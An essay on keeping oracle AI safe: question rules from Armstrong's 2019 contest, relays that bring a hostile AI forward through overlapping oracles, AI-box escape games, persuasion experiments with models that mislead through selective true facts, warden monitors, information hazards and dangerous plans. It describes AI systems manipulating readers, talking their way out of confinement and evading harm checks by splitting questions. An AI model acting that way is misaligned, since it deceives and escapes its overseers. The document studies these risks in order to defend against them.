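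Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

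Independent checking has been slow. Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant and only one of these had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In November he wrote on his blog that nobody had yet systematically tested the Lean files, though he had no reason to expect them to fail. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the Lean code could easily assume that Lean had verified the main result.

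Running a checker can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could not confirm that the code compiled until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the October results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. Several mathematicians suspect the model chose some of the problems itself, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

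Under the four-step procedure, OpenAI would have held back more than half of the manuscripts, including the three it withdrew. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said the company should have announced the verified ones first. The extra work need not be prohibitive. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

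## Choosing which questions may be asked

Most forecasts and advice come without a proof, so people who want them need some other protection. One option is to decide in advance which questions to ask the oracle. The question determines what the oracle has to think about, what form its answer takes, and how and when the grader scores it. A careless question can therefore undo the protection built into the oracle's design.

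### Technical subjects only

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2012 that an oracle confined to technical subjects would be safer than a general one. A question about the strength of an alloy gives the oracle little reason to discuss anyone's hopes or fears, and engineers can check the answer by testing the alloy. But they doubted that anyone could separate technical subjects from those that involve people.

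Even the answers to questions about physical quantities can depend on people. A city's electricity use tomorrow evening depends on how many residents stay in to watch a football final, so an oracle needs a good model of them to forecast it well. How long a bridge lasts depends on drivers and future maintenance budgets.

Restricting what people ask does not limit what the oracle knows. An oracle that learned from human writing could work a plea into a report about alloys. Limiting the questions therefore protects people best when the answer is also short, such as a melting point.

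### Questions that a machine can grade

Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the counterfactual oracle to questions that people can specify fully enough for an automatic grader to score the answer. For example, a hospital that wants to ask "Will this medical treatment work?" would first have to specify the patients, the dose, the measure of success and the record that the grader will read.

The oracle must also predict that the hospital will try the treatment even when an erasure hides the answer. Suppose the treatment has an 80 percent chance of working, but the oracle estimates only a 60 percent chance that the hospital will run the trial in that case. If the grader records a failure whenever there is no trial, the best-scoring forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent. Doctors who read that number might abandon a good treatment.

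A precise question can also miss what the questioner cares about. One entrant in *Contest* had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that asked whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters expected no lasting peace and gave a low probability. The countries signed, and the treaty broke down two days later. A questioner relying on the best-scoring forecast would have expected a treaty without learning that it would be worthless. A vague question such as "Will this country be safe?" has a different problem, because the oracle would have to predict the opinions of whoever judges safety.

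The measure of success can encourage harm. In another entry, the oracle is asked for the ingredients of a new material and rewarded according to the price the patent rights fetch at auction. A commenter pointed out that the oracle could earn the most by inventing something obviously dangerous, because governments would bid heavily to keep the invention from each other.

### Answers that do not depend on being announced

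A low-bandwidth oracle needs questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those that let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. For example, if a party has ten little-known candidates for leader, the one a respected oracle names will attract donors and reporters.

This rule excludes many of the questions that matter most. The date of an earthquake does not depend on the forecast, but the number of deaths does, because people who hear the forecast may leave. A counterfactual oracle can answer the question about deaths if city officials want to know how many people would die without a warning. The questioner also has to judge how people would react to an answer, and may judge wrongly.

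### No open requests for plans or messages

An open request lets the oracle choose from an enormous range of texts, and usually nobody can say in advance how to grade the result. Several contest entries were open requests, including one for an ordered list of the questions that people should put to the oracle. Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of options, and asked how anyone would reward a counterfactual oracle for a list that nobody sees. Another commenter warned that if the oracle chooses the later questions, one episode influences the next, which resetting the oracle is supposed to prevent.

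Another entrant wanted to ask "What is good?" Armstrong answered that the grader would already need a definition of good to score the reply. He told someone who had listed questions about AI and global risks that a counterfactual oracle might be able to answer them after some changes, but that unrestricted answers would be highly dangerous.

However, an open request can be reworded as a forecast. "What should our economic policy be?" breaks the rule, but it can be replaced with "What will the finance ministry's expert panel recommend in March?" The answer would be just as long, and the grader can compare it with the panel's report. Some of the most successful contest entries used this kind of rewording.

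### The 2019 contest

Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful. He set aside $350 for the best question for each of the two designs and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. Entrants posted their questions publicly by the end of August 2019 and said which design each was for. After seeing some early entries, Armstrong also required entrants to state how long the episode would last and how the outcome would become a reward before the episode ended. An entrant who wanted to use several oracles on one problem had to explain why that would work.

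Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*. Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle with a group of entries. He and William_S shared the other main prize, Wei Dai for a question about crime and William_S for proposing that a low-bandwidth oracle criticize plans. The largest of the smaller awards, $150, went to a user called cousin_it for finding a flaw in the use of oracles. Armstrong divided the rest among four people, one of whom had suggested using oracles to measure how predictable history was.

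Armstrong preferred counterfactual questions about what people would have achieved unaided. One submitted question of this kind asks how a citizens' assembly would vote on a proposed law after months of hearing experts. The question was modelled on the Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens that considered abortion. A machine can grade a forecast of the vote by comparing it with the count, but it can't grade an answer to "Should the law change?"

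Such questions could save a lot of work. If a study costs $500,000 and people carry it out only when the oracle's answer is erased, which happens 1 percent of the time, the average cost is $5,000 per question. But the answer is only as good as the people it predicts. A commenter made this point about asking for the essay an expert would write on coffee's importance to the US economy.

In his winning question about crime, Wei Dai proposes asking a low-bandwidth oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The oracle names a location and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. If the police find enough evidence, they conduct a more thorough search of the people it implicates, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. Dai calls the result a "minimally intrusive police state" that might be used to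 prevent threats to humanity.

This oracle probably does not have a low bandwidth. If its map divides the world's land into squares 100 metres across and allows ten places to look in each, there are about 150 billion possible answers, or 37 bits. The reward also depends on what the searchers conclude, so the oracle could get as much reward for identifying an innocent person whose browsing history looks incriminating as for identifying a real plotter.

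A companion entry describes a counterfactual oracle that forecasts crimes, with an automatic grader that checks the forecasts against a database of actual crimes. The entry notes that such an oracle cannot predict a crime that successfully disables it or its grader, because it never receives a reward for that forecast. The oracle can therefore greatly underestimate the danger. Suppose an attack on the oracle has a 10 percent chance of happening and a 90 percent chance of destroying the grader if it does. Out of 100 such cases, the grader survives 91, and an attack occurred in only one of those. An oracle trained on the surviving cases would put the chance of an attack at about 1 percent.

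### Limits on how far ahead the oracle looks

The flaw that cousin_it found affects questions about what people will write. In cousin_it's entry, the questioner promises that if an erasure hides the oracle's answer, she will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message she can to her past self. The oracle predicts that message, which might contain scientific results or the location of a disaster. But a hostile AI might take control during the week and write the message instead. An accurate oracle, even one with no bad motive, would then predict the hostile AI's text, and people would read it before that AI existed.

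Oracles whose prediction ranges overlap can pass the text further back in time. Suppose a hostile AI would otherwise appear on day 20, and people consult oracles on days 5, 10 and 15, each predicting seven days ahead. The day 15 oracle can pick up the text from day 20, and the earlier oracles can pass it back to day 5.

1. The oracle on day 15 predicts a message from day 22. The hostile AI is in control by then, so people read its text on day 15, and the text persuades them to build the AI immediately.
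2. The oracle on day 10 predicts a message from day 17. Even if an erasure hides this oracle's answer, people will read the text on day 15 and build the AI, so the AI also writes the message on day 17.
3. The oracle on day 5 predicts a message from day 12, which the AI writes because people read its text on day 10.

The hostile AI therefore arrives about 15 days early, and a longer series of oracles could bring it forward much further.

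As a precaution, cousin_it suggested using only short-range oracles and never consulting one while still within the range of another. This would require worldwide agreement, and it would protect people today only if others kept to it later, when they would be tempted to allow longer ranges. The discussion then led to a milder rule, under which everyone stops using oracles for *N* days whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that looks *N* days ahead.

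In the example, an erasure on day 10 would stop people from consulting an oracle on day 15. They would still be in control on day 17 and write the message themselves, so the oracle on day 10 would predict a harmless message. The oracle on day 15 would still predict the hostile AI's message from day 22. The rule therefore breaks the relay but allows a single jump of up to seven days.

The longer the range, the more time people lose to the rule. If they consult one oracle once a day and each consultation has a 1 percent chance of erasure, they lose a week after every hundred days or so, which is about 7 percent of the time. With a range of one year, they lose almost four-fifths of the time. One entrant proposed insurance to compensate customers for the interruptions. But if twenty owners each ran a seven-day oracle on these terms, an erasure would happen every five or six days on average, and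 all twenty would then have to stop for a week.

Armstrong found no fully satisfactory solution to the relay. He thought the relay could speed up the arrival of a hostile AI that was coming anyway, but could not create one. He also thought the AI would have to gain control before the end of the oracle's prediction range, so a range of a few minutes would leave it very little time. Oracle owners could also agree on a date that no prediction range may cross. This would protect every oracle used before that date, unless a hostile AI appeared earlier by itself.

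Armstrong also considered an oracle that seeks reward. Such an oracle could hide a message in the last digits of a number, and a hostile AI could make the oracle's forecast come true in return. He later came to think the relay might create a hostile AI, because two oracles running at once might each include the design of an AI that would reward the other.

All of this is speculative. Wei Dai pointed out that the hostile AI must spend effort in a world where nobody read the oracle's answer to gain influence in another world where somebody did. An AI that cares only about its own world would have no reason to do this. Another commenter thought cousin_it's initial advice to avoid these oracles entirely was too categorical, since using them might sometimes still be the best option. The concern is greatest for long texts, and it grows with the chance that a hostile AI will appear within the oracle's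 range.

One entrant tried to keep some of the benefit of long texts without letting anyone read them. The oracle would supply a large sample of messages that people might write, and a program would report only a statistic about them, with random noise added. The noise would ensure that changing one message could alter the probability of any report by no more than about 1 percent. If a hostile AI wrote ten messages out of a hundred, it could then alter that probability by at most about 10 percent (a factor of 1.01¹⁰). Another entrant replied that this would rule out many of the most desirable questions, including all those they had proposed.

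### Why a short range can backfire

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines the same danger in a system that only predicts text. If people ask for an extraordinary achievement, the system has to infer who could have produced it. The paper compares this with asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess, whose players would most likely have been people in 1990 but almost certainly machines by 2022.

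Shortening the range leaves less time for a hostile AI to appear, but it also makes the achievement less likely to be the work of people. Suppose the system estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret and would publish a fake cure for dementia. If people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing a real cure within a year, the fake accounts for about 9 percent of the cases in which a cure appears. If the range is one week and people's chance falls to 1 in 1,000,000, the fake accounts for about 99 percent.

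The paper concludes that a request is unsafe if the chance that people would fulfil it is lower than the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists. A time limit therefore has to be combined with a limit on how ambitious the requests are. Another option is to train the system only on old data and ask it about the period up to the present, because such an AI is less likely to have existed in the past. But this gives up a lot of useful data. Asking an up-to-date system about an invented past is riskier, because it may conclude that this past is fictional or was manipulated by a hostile AI.

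### Enforcing the rules

Somebody has to apply the rules to each question. A program can check that a question comes with a list of answers, a closing date and a source for the result, but it cannot easily determine whether an announcement would change the outcome. Armstrong judged the contest entries himself and sent several back for missing details. Reviewing questions this way would be slow if an oracle received thousands a day.

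Bengio and colleagues propose an automatic check on answers. The predictor estimates the odds of a specified harm if the operators release an answer and if they withhold it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would multiply the odds by more than a set factor. With a factor of 2, it would withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million, but release one that raised it from 20 to 30 percent, because the odds would rise only from 0.25 to 0.43. For harms that are already likely, designers would need a lower factor or a separate limit on the absolute increase in risk.

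A questioner can get around either kind of check by splitting a forbidden question into permitted ones. Suppose each of ten answers passes the check but multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by about 58, which turns a risk of one in a million into one in 17,000. A check that compared each answer with the situation before the series began would stop at the second question, where the odds have risen by a factor of 2.25, but it would need a way to identify which questions belong together.

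Some contest entries show how a series of predictions can produce a plan. In "Debate prep", a campaign asks a counterfactual oracle how a coming debate will go, prepares its candidate, and asks again until the candidate consistently wins. The oracle only makes predictions, but the campaign ends up with a strategy for persuading voters. In "Superintelligent Agents", the oracle also only makes predictions, but the system as a whole acts on them. A committee asks what would happen after each of several actions, then asks which action it would recommend if it knew those results, and carries out the answer.

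People may also split a question for safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers dividing a large research task into modest pieces that people could plausibly finish soon, then asking about each one. The answers must not be used in later questions, because a year's research appearing overnight would look like the work of an AI. Even then, if each of 100 answers has an independent 1 percent chance of coming from a hostile AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The risk grows more slowly if the same facts determine the source of every answer.

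### What the permitted questions are worth

An oracle that follows all these rules could still be very useful. It could forecast natural events, make short-term predictions for businesses and governments, and report the results of studies without people having to run them. It could not supply an idea that no person would have had, or trace the effects of a policy over thirty years. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts a similar limit. It treats requests for work beyond any conceivable human society as unsafe, and expects people to need other techniques for more capable systems. Mathematical proofs are the main exception, because people can accept a proof that no human would have found. The rules therefore exclude much of what would make a superintelligent oracle more valuable than a good team of experts.

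A contest entry about earthquakes meets every rule. People ask whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area within a given time. The oracle gets 0 for "no", 1/*p* − 1 for a correct "yes", and −1 for a false alarm, where *p* is a threshold that people choose. If the oracle puts the chance of an earthquake at *q*, the expected reward for "yes" is

*q*(1/*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = *q*/*p* − 1,

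which is positive only when *q* is greater than *p*. A city that wants a warning whenever the risk exceeds 5 percent would set the reward for a correct warning at 19.

The table applies the rules to this question and four others.

| Question | What the rules allow | What they object to | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a magnitude 6 earthquake strike this district within 30 days? | Technical subject; instruments record the result; the forecast cannot affect it | Nothing | Admit for either design |
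| Will this drug raise five-year survival? | A trial can settle it | The hospital must run the trial after an erasure; the range is long; patients may react to the forecast | Ask a counterfactual oracle about survival at 90 days |
| Which district will have the most burglaries next month? | Short list and short range | It concerns people; police who read the answer will patrol there and may deter or record more burglaries | Ask a counterfactual oracle, and grade it on a household survey |
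| What will the leading physics journal publish in 2040? | A program can compare the texts | The answer is long, and a hostile AI could appear before 2040 | Reject, or ask for next month's titles |
| How can our party win the election? | Nothing | It asks for an open plan to influence people, and nobody has defined how to grade it | Reject |

The replacement for the drug question is safer but less informative. A drug can keep patients alive for 90 days but make no difference after five years, so the hospital would still need a long trial to answer its original question.

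## Reading answers without being manipulated

Even a question that satisfies every rule can get an answer that manipulates its reader. The oracle may lie. It may say only true things, but choose and word them to push the reader towards one decision. It may also persuade without aiming to, because its training rewarded answers that people found convincing. Sycophancy is one result of such training, but an answer can also convince people by being confident, fluent or detailed.

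False answers are the easiest to catch, because one failed check exposes them, provided somebody is able to check. Accidental persuasion shows up if operators compare how often readers accept the oracle's answers with how often those answers turn out to be right. A selection of true statements can pass both tests. Suppose a town council asks whether to replace an old bridge, and the oracle could give either of these summaries:

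- The bridge has carried traffic for 60 years without a failure. Inspectors found 46 of its 50 supports sound. A new bridge would cost £40 million and close the road for two years.
- Inspectors found corrosion in four of the bridge's 50 supports, up from two five years ago. Two bridges of the same design have collapsed since 2010. A new bridge would last about 80 years.

Both summaries of the bridge can be true in every sentence and pass a fact-check, but the council would probably keep the bridge after reading one and replace it after reading the other. Each summary misleads by what it leaves out, and the council can't see that without already knowing the facts it asked for. An omission isn't suspicious in itself, since every summary has to leave something out.

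*JANUS* (2026), which tests whether language models mislead people with accurate facts, draws on older research into how people do the same. Their methods include changing the order of arguments, giving numbers with more or less precision, and "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers changed 27.6 percent of people's decisions on average, and that 2.8 percent were harmful changes. Models still affected decisions when they had to use the same information and could vary only the wording.

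### The box-escape games

The earliest evidence that an AI might talk its way out of a box comes from role-play. In 2002, Yudkowsky met people who couldn't imagine any message that would make them release a boxed AI. He offered to play the AI in a text chat of at least two hours, with them as gatekeeper, and to pay $10 if he failed. He persuaded Nathan Russell to release him in March and David McFadzean in July, the second time with $20 at stake.

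Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for later games. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what they said. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports playing three more games for much higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

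Other players have had mixed results. Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* was a software engineer who had thought losing was impossible, but gave in after about four hours to an opponent they lived with. The AI player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

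Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate of about 15 to 95 percent even if the players had been a random sample, which they were not. In 2002 he said he would play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine giving in. Such people are confident, but they may also take arguments about AI unusually seriously. He dropped this policy for the three later games because the money tempted him, and he thought those gatekeepers were merely curious. Players may also publish surprising results more often than expected ones. A commenter on the software engineer's post had won as gatekeeper and suspected that others who "predictably" won hadn't reported it either.

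Because the transcripts are secret, nobody can judge whether the winning arguments would work on a real guard. Another commenter pointed out that a gatekeeper might have given in to help publicize the danger of AI, and suggested letting a trusted third party read the log to rule this out. Money may also matter, since both of Yudkowsky's losses came in the high-stakes games. One reader offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could get past him, and predicted that nobody would accept.

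The games show that a forewarned person can lose to text alone. They provide little evidence of how often an oracle would succeed, because some of the rules make the AI's task harder than an oracle's and others make it easier. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine hasn't lost under the rules, though a real oracle could escape that way. But the gatekeeper also has to stay in the conversation and decide alone, while an oracle's operators don't have to do either.

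### How persuasive current systems are

Large experiments now give much better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted about something non-political.

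The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than AI.

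The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, but the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Its lead disappeared only when it had to write at human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants hardly noticed the inaccuracies. The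 share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had made things up.

These effects were measured in paid volunteers talking to strangers about questions on which most had little at stake. The effects also fade. In a follow-up survey a median of 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. After four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

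An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured how making models more persuasive affects their accuracy. The study had 19 models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. One method used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, then sent that reply. For open models, this increased the effect on opinions by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

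Other changes reduced accuracy much more. Telling a model to argue using facts and evidence was the most persuasive instruction, but it lowered the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 78 to 62 percent. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A superintelligent oracle might be able to make just as many claims without the errors. It could then be at least as persuasive as these models, and fact-checkers would find no errors.

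### Whether training would select for manipulation

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still doubt that an oracle would manipulate anyone. In both sets of persuasion experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade, and in the games Yudkowsky was trying to win. The results therefore measure the ability to persuade, which an oracle would use only if training gave it a reason to. The system that chose among 12 replies became more persuasive because the researchers selected for replies that changed minds. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for its effect on readers, so its training would not select for that effect.

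This is a good reply to the fear that any capable oracle will try to manipulate its readers. The reply is weaker for an oracle that learns from human approval, because training then rewards convincing the judge, whether or not anybody intends it. The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that ordinary product training can make a model more persuasive. However, OpenAI has not said exactly what it changed, and the researchers told both versions to persuade, so the comparison doesn't show that either would try to persuade someone who had only asked a question. The work on rhetorical misalignment is closer to that case, and the harmful changes in that work were rare.

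### Asking several oracles

Readers can protect themselves without settling this dispute, because most safeguards work the same way whether an answer misleads by design or by accident. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. A lie then succeeds only if every oracle tells it, which is unlikely if the oracles are very different and don't know each other's goals.

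This argument is untested, and its strength depends on the question. If there are 1,000 equally plausible false answers and two oracles each pick one at random, they agree one time in 1,000. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two lying oracles always agree. Oracles with similar training may also make the same honest mistakes, or both choose the answer the questioner obviously hopes for. For the bridge, a second summary would help even if both were true, because each might contain facts the other left out.

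The same paper recommends waiting until the oracle has answered, then checking a random sample of its answers to questions that people could solve themselves, given time. If all 1,000 answers in a sample are correct, the operators can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of the oracle's answers to such questions are wrong. But this check would not distinguish between the two bridge summaries, because both would count as correct.

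### Putting another system between the oracle and the reader

A second system can restate an answer in neutral language, list what the answer omits or warn the reader. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings with 120 people who each made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as whom to hire and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal. It achieved that goal 65.4 percent of the time when people had no help, and 30.4 percent when a second model read the conversation and privately warned them. The second model was weaker than the adviser, which is encouraging for people who want to use a model they trust to supervise a more capable one.

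The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. The warnings protected people least in hiring, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. There, the second model too often mistook honest advisers' discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. As with the bridge summaries, it is hard to tell fair emphasis from unfair emphasis.

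An oracle could defeat this safeguard by writing an answer that sways the second system too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found that models choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. Giving them more information brought the difference within 10 points in only 2 of 18 comparisons. The study tested only models that answer directly, and it cites other work in which models that reason first were largely unaffected, so a reasoning model would be the better choice for the second system. A restatement can also give both versions of each figure, such as "46 supports sound, 4 corroded", but it can't restore an omitted fact that the second system doesn't know.

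### Separating the reader from the decision

Yudkowsky's rules give one gatekeeper sole power to release the AI and forbid consulting friends. A commenter on one of the games said he would respond to a real AI by thinking overnight and asking other smart people. Yudkowsky proposed a variant in which the AI must convince either a majority of a committee or all its members, but left it to others to try.

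The voting rule makes a large difference. Suppose an oracle has a 60 percent chance of persuading any one person, and five people judge its answer independently. If all five must agree, the oracle has a 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, chance of success. Under a majority vote it needs to persuade only three, and its chance rises to about 68 percent, which is worse than relying on a single gatekeeper. In practice the five judgments would not be independent, because an argument that convinces one person may convince the rest for the same reason.

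An organization can keep the oracle's answer from the decision-makers. One person reads the answer and fills in a form with the facts they asked for, and they see only the form. This shields them from the oracle's wording, but the oracle still chooses which facts to report. The method also fails if the reader is persuaded and starts campaigning for the oracle's conclusion.

### Deciding the rule before seeing the answer

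The council could write down in advance that it will replace the bridge if the chance of a collapse within ten years is above 1 percent, and then ask the oracle only for that number. The wording of a summary would no longer matter. But the rule has to cover everything important, and the council may not know what all the important factors are.

An oracle that knows the rule can also shift its answer across the threshold. If the true chance is 0.9 percent and it reports 1.1 percent, its expected squared error rises by only 0.002², or 0.000004. An oracle with even a slight interest in the decision could therefore change it while barely increasing its expected error. The council can make this harder by keeping the threshold secret.

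A rule is also useless if people abandon it. One commenter on the game that the AI player lost said he would answer every offer with the same refusal, which he compared to being bored for two hours. That is easy for a gatekeeper who wants nothing from the AI, but someone questioning an oracle wants to learn something. The software engineer had firmly resolved to refuse and gave in anyway. A written rule that somebody else enforces should hold better than a private resolution, though nobody tested this in the games.

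### Shorter conversations and a delay

Limiting conversation has the most direct experimental support. In the 2025 study, talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a single 200-word message from it. In the 2026 experiments, forcing AI to write at human length and speed lowered its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. But the single messages still moved opinions by about 7 points, and the slower AI moved them by nearly 10.

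A strict length limit can also make selection worse. An honest oracle with room for only three sentences has to leave out most of what it knows about the bridge, and its omissions look the same as a manipulative oracle's. A short list of permitted answers avoids this because it leaves no room for an argument. An oracle could also get around a limit on each conversation by influencing the same people over repeated conversations, though nobody yet knows whether the effects add up.

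Readers can also wait before they act, because the effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month, so a month's delay would remove more than half of it. A city can't wait that long after a flood warning, and waiting does little good if the council rereads the summary on the morning of the vote.

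## True answers that are dangerous to know or to follow

A delay can weaken an oracle's persuasive effect, but it doesn't make a dangerous fact safer. Even a perfectly honest oracle with no goals, which consequence-invariant training aims to produce, could therefore do harm. Someone could use its true answers to hurt people, or people could carry out a plan it found and discover the plan's other effects too late.

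### Knowledge that helps someone do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of its categories matter most for oracles. A data hazard is specific dangerous information, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable developer can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out a dangerous possibility that was already public, which saves an attacker from searching for it.

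Limiting the oracle to short answers helps mainly with data hazards, since a blueprint takes many bits, while an idea hazard may need only one bit. Bostrom points out that merely showing that something like a nuclear bomb is possible can make others more likely to build it. If a government asks whether a much cheaper type of weapon could work, and a reliable oracle answers yes, anyone who hears the answer knows that the research is worth funding. An attention hazard can also be short. If a ministry asks which of 32 public buildings most needs protection, the answer takes only five bits and names a building whose location is already public, but it tells an attacker where to strike.

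Keeping an oracle's answers secret may not be enough to prevent harm. Bostrom describes a country that can keep its weapons secret from rivals for only about one generation of technology. Inventing new generations faster would bring both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive, without increasing the country's lead. An oracle that did decades of military research in a year could have this effect even if every answer went only to the government that asked.

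The questioner usually can't tell how dangerous an answer is until they have read it, and by then they can't forget it. A farmers' cooperative might ask why its wheat failed and receive an explanation that also shows how to destroy wheat elsewhere. A reviewer could not have foreseen this from the question. Bostrom concludes that information hazards are "often non-obvious".

He thinks the best response to hazardous information is in many cases to do nothing, because the benefits of the information are much larger than the risk and ignorance is often more dangerous. He warns that secrecy tends to serve the people who control the secrets, and that clumsy suppression attracts attention. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An oracle's operators therefore need a way to find the few answers worth withholding without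 treating every useful fact as a threat.

### Plans that do more than people asked

An answer can also be dangerous to people who mean well. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares AI systems that only propose plans to Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky calls such a system a tool. It calculates which action would maximize some quantity, then shows the user that action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. An agent would carry out the action instead. Karnofsky sees no reason to expect a tool to trick the user, since nothing in its instructions rewards it for doing so.

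Yudkowsky replied the same year that such a planner could still be dangerous. It must search an enormous number of possible plans for one that scores well, and a scoring rule that sounds sensible in English can favour a terrible plan when a program maximizes the score. A commenter on the repost imagined someone asking a tool for peace on earth and pressing Enter to carry out its proposal, with only crickets left two years later. A speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues more generally that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, not in the AI that makes the decisions.

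Searching for the best plan can turn a rare danger into a likely one. For example, a country might ask an oracle for the plan that would reduce malaria most within a year, and the oracle might score a million plans on that basis alone. If a hundred of them would cause a disaster that the score ignores, such as killing the insects that pollinate crops, a plan drawn at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous. But if those hundred plans also reduce malaria the most, because their methods are so drastic, the plan with the highest score is certain to be one of them.

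Karnofsky answers that people can inspect the plan before using it. An honest oracle makes inspection more effective because the health ministry can ask what the plan would do to crops and get a true answer, but someone has to think of that question.

Inspection also becomes less reliable if people keep asking for another plan. Suppose the ministry's inspectors notice the problem in 90 percent of harmful plans and ask for the next-best plan each time they reject one. They have a 10 percent chance of approving the first harmful plan they see. If they continue down the list, the chance that they reject all hundred harmful plans is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. They will almost certainly approve a harmful plan, typically after about ten attempts.

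This calculation assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent. If all hundred plans kill pollinators, the ministry only has to discover the problem once to add it to the score and rule them all out. So the ministry should work out why a plan failed and correct the score before asking for another.

Inspection works well for a driving route because the driver understands roads. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an oracle that recommends a molecule as a cancer cure when no human can verify that the molecule will behave as the oracle says. Asking for an explanation may not help, since the oracle could have chosen its plan by comparing billions of alternatives. If people accepted only plans they fully understood, they would lose many of the plans that only a superintelligent oracle could find. Karnofsky's reply is therefore strongest for plans in fields that people already know well.

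### Screening answers before release

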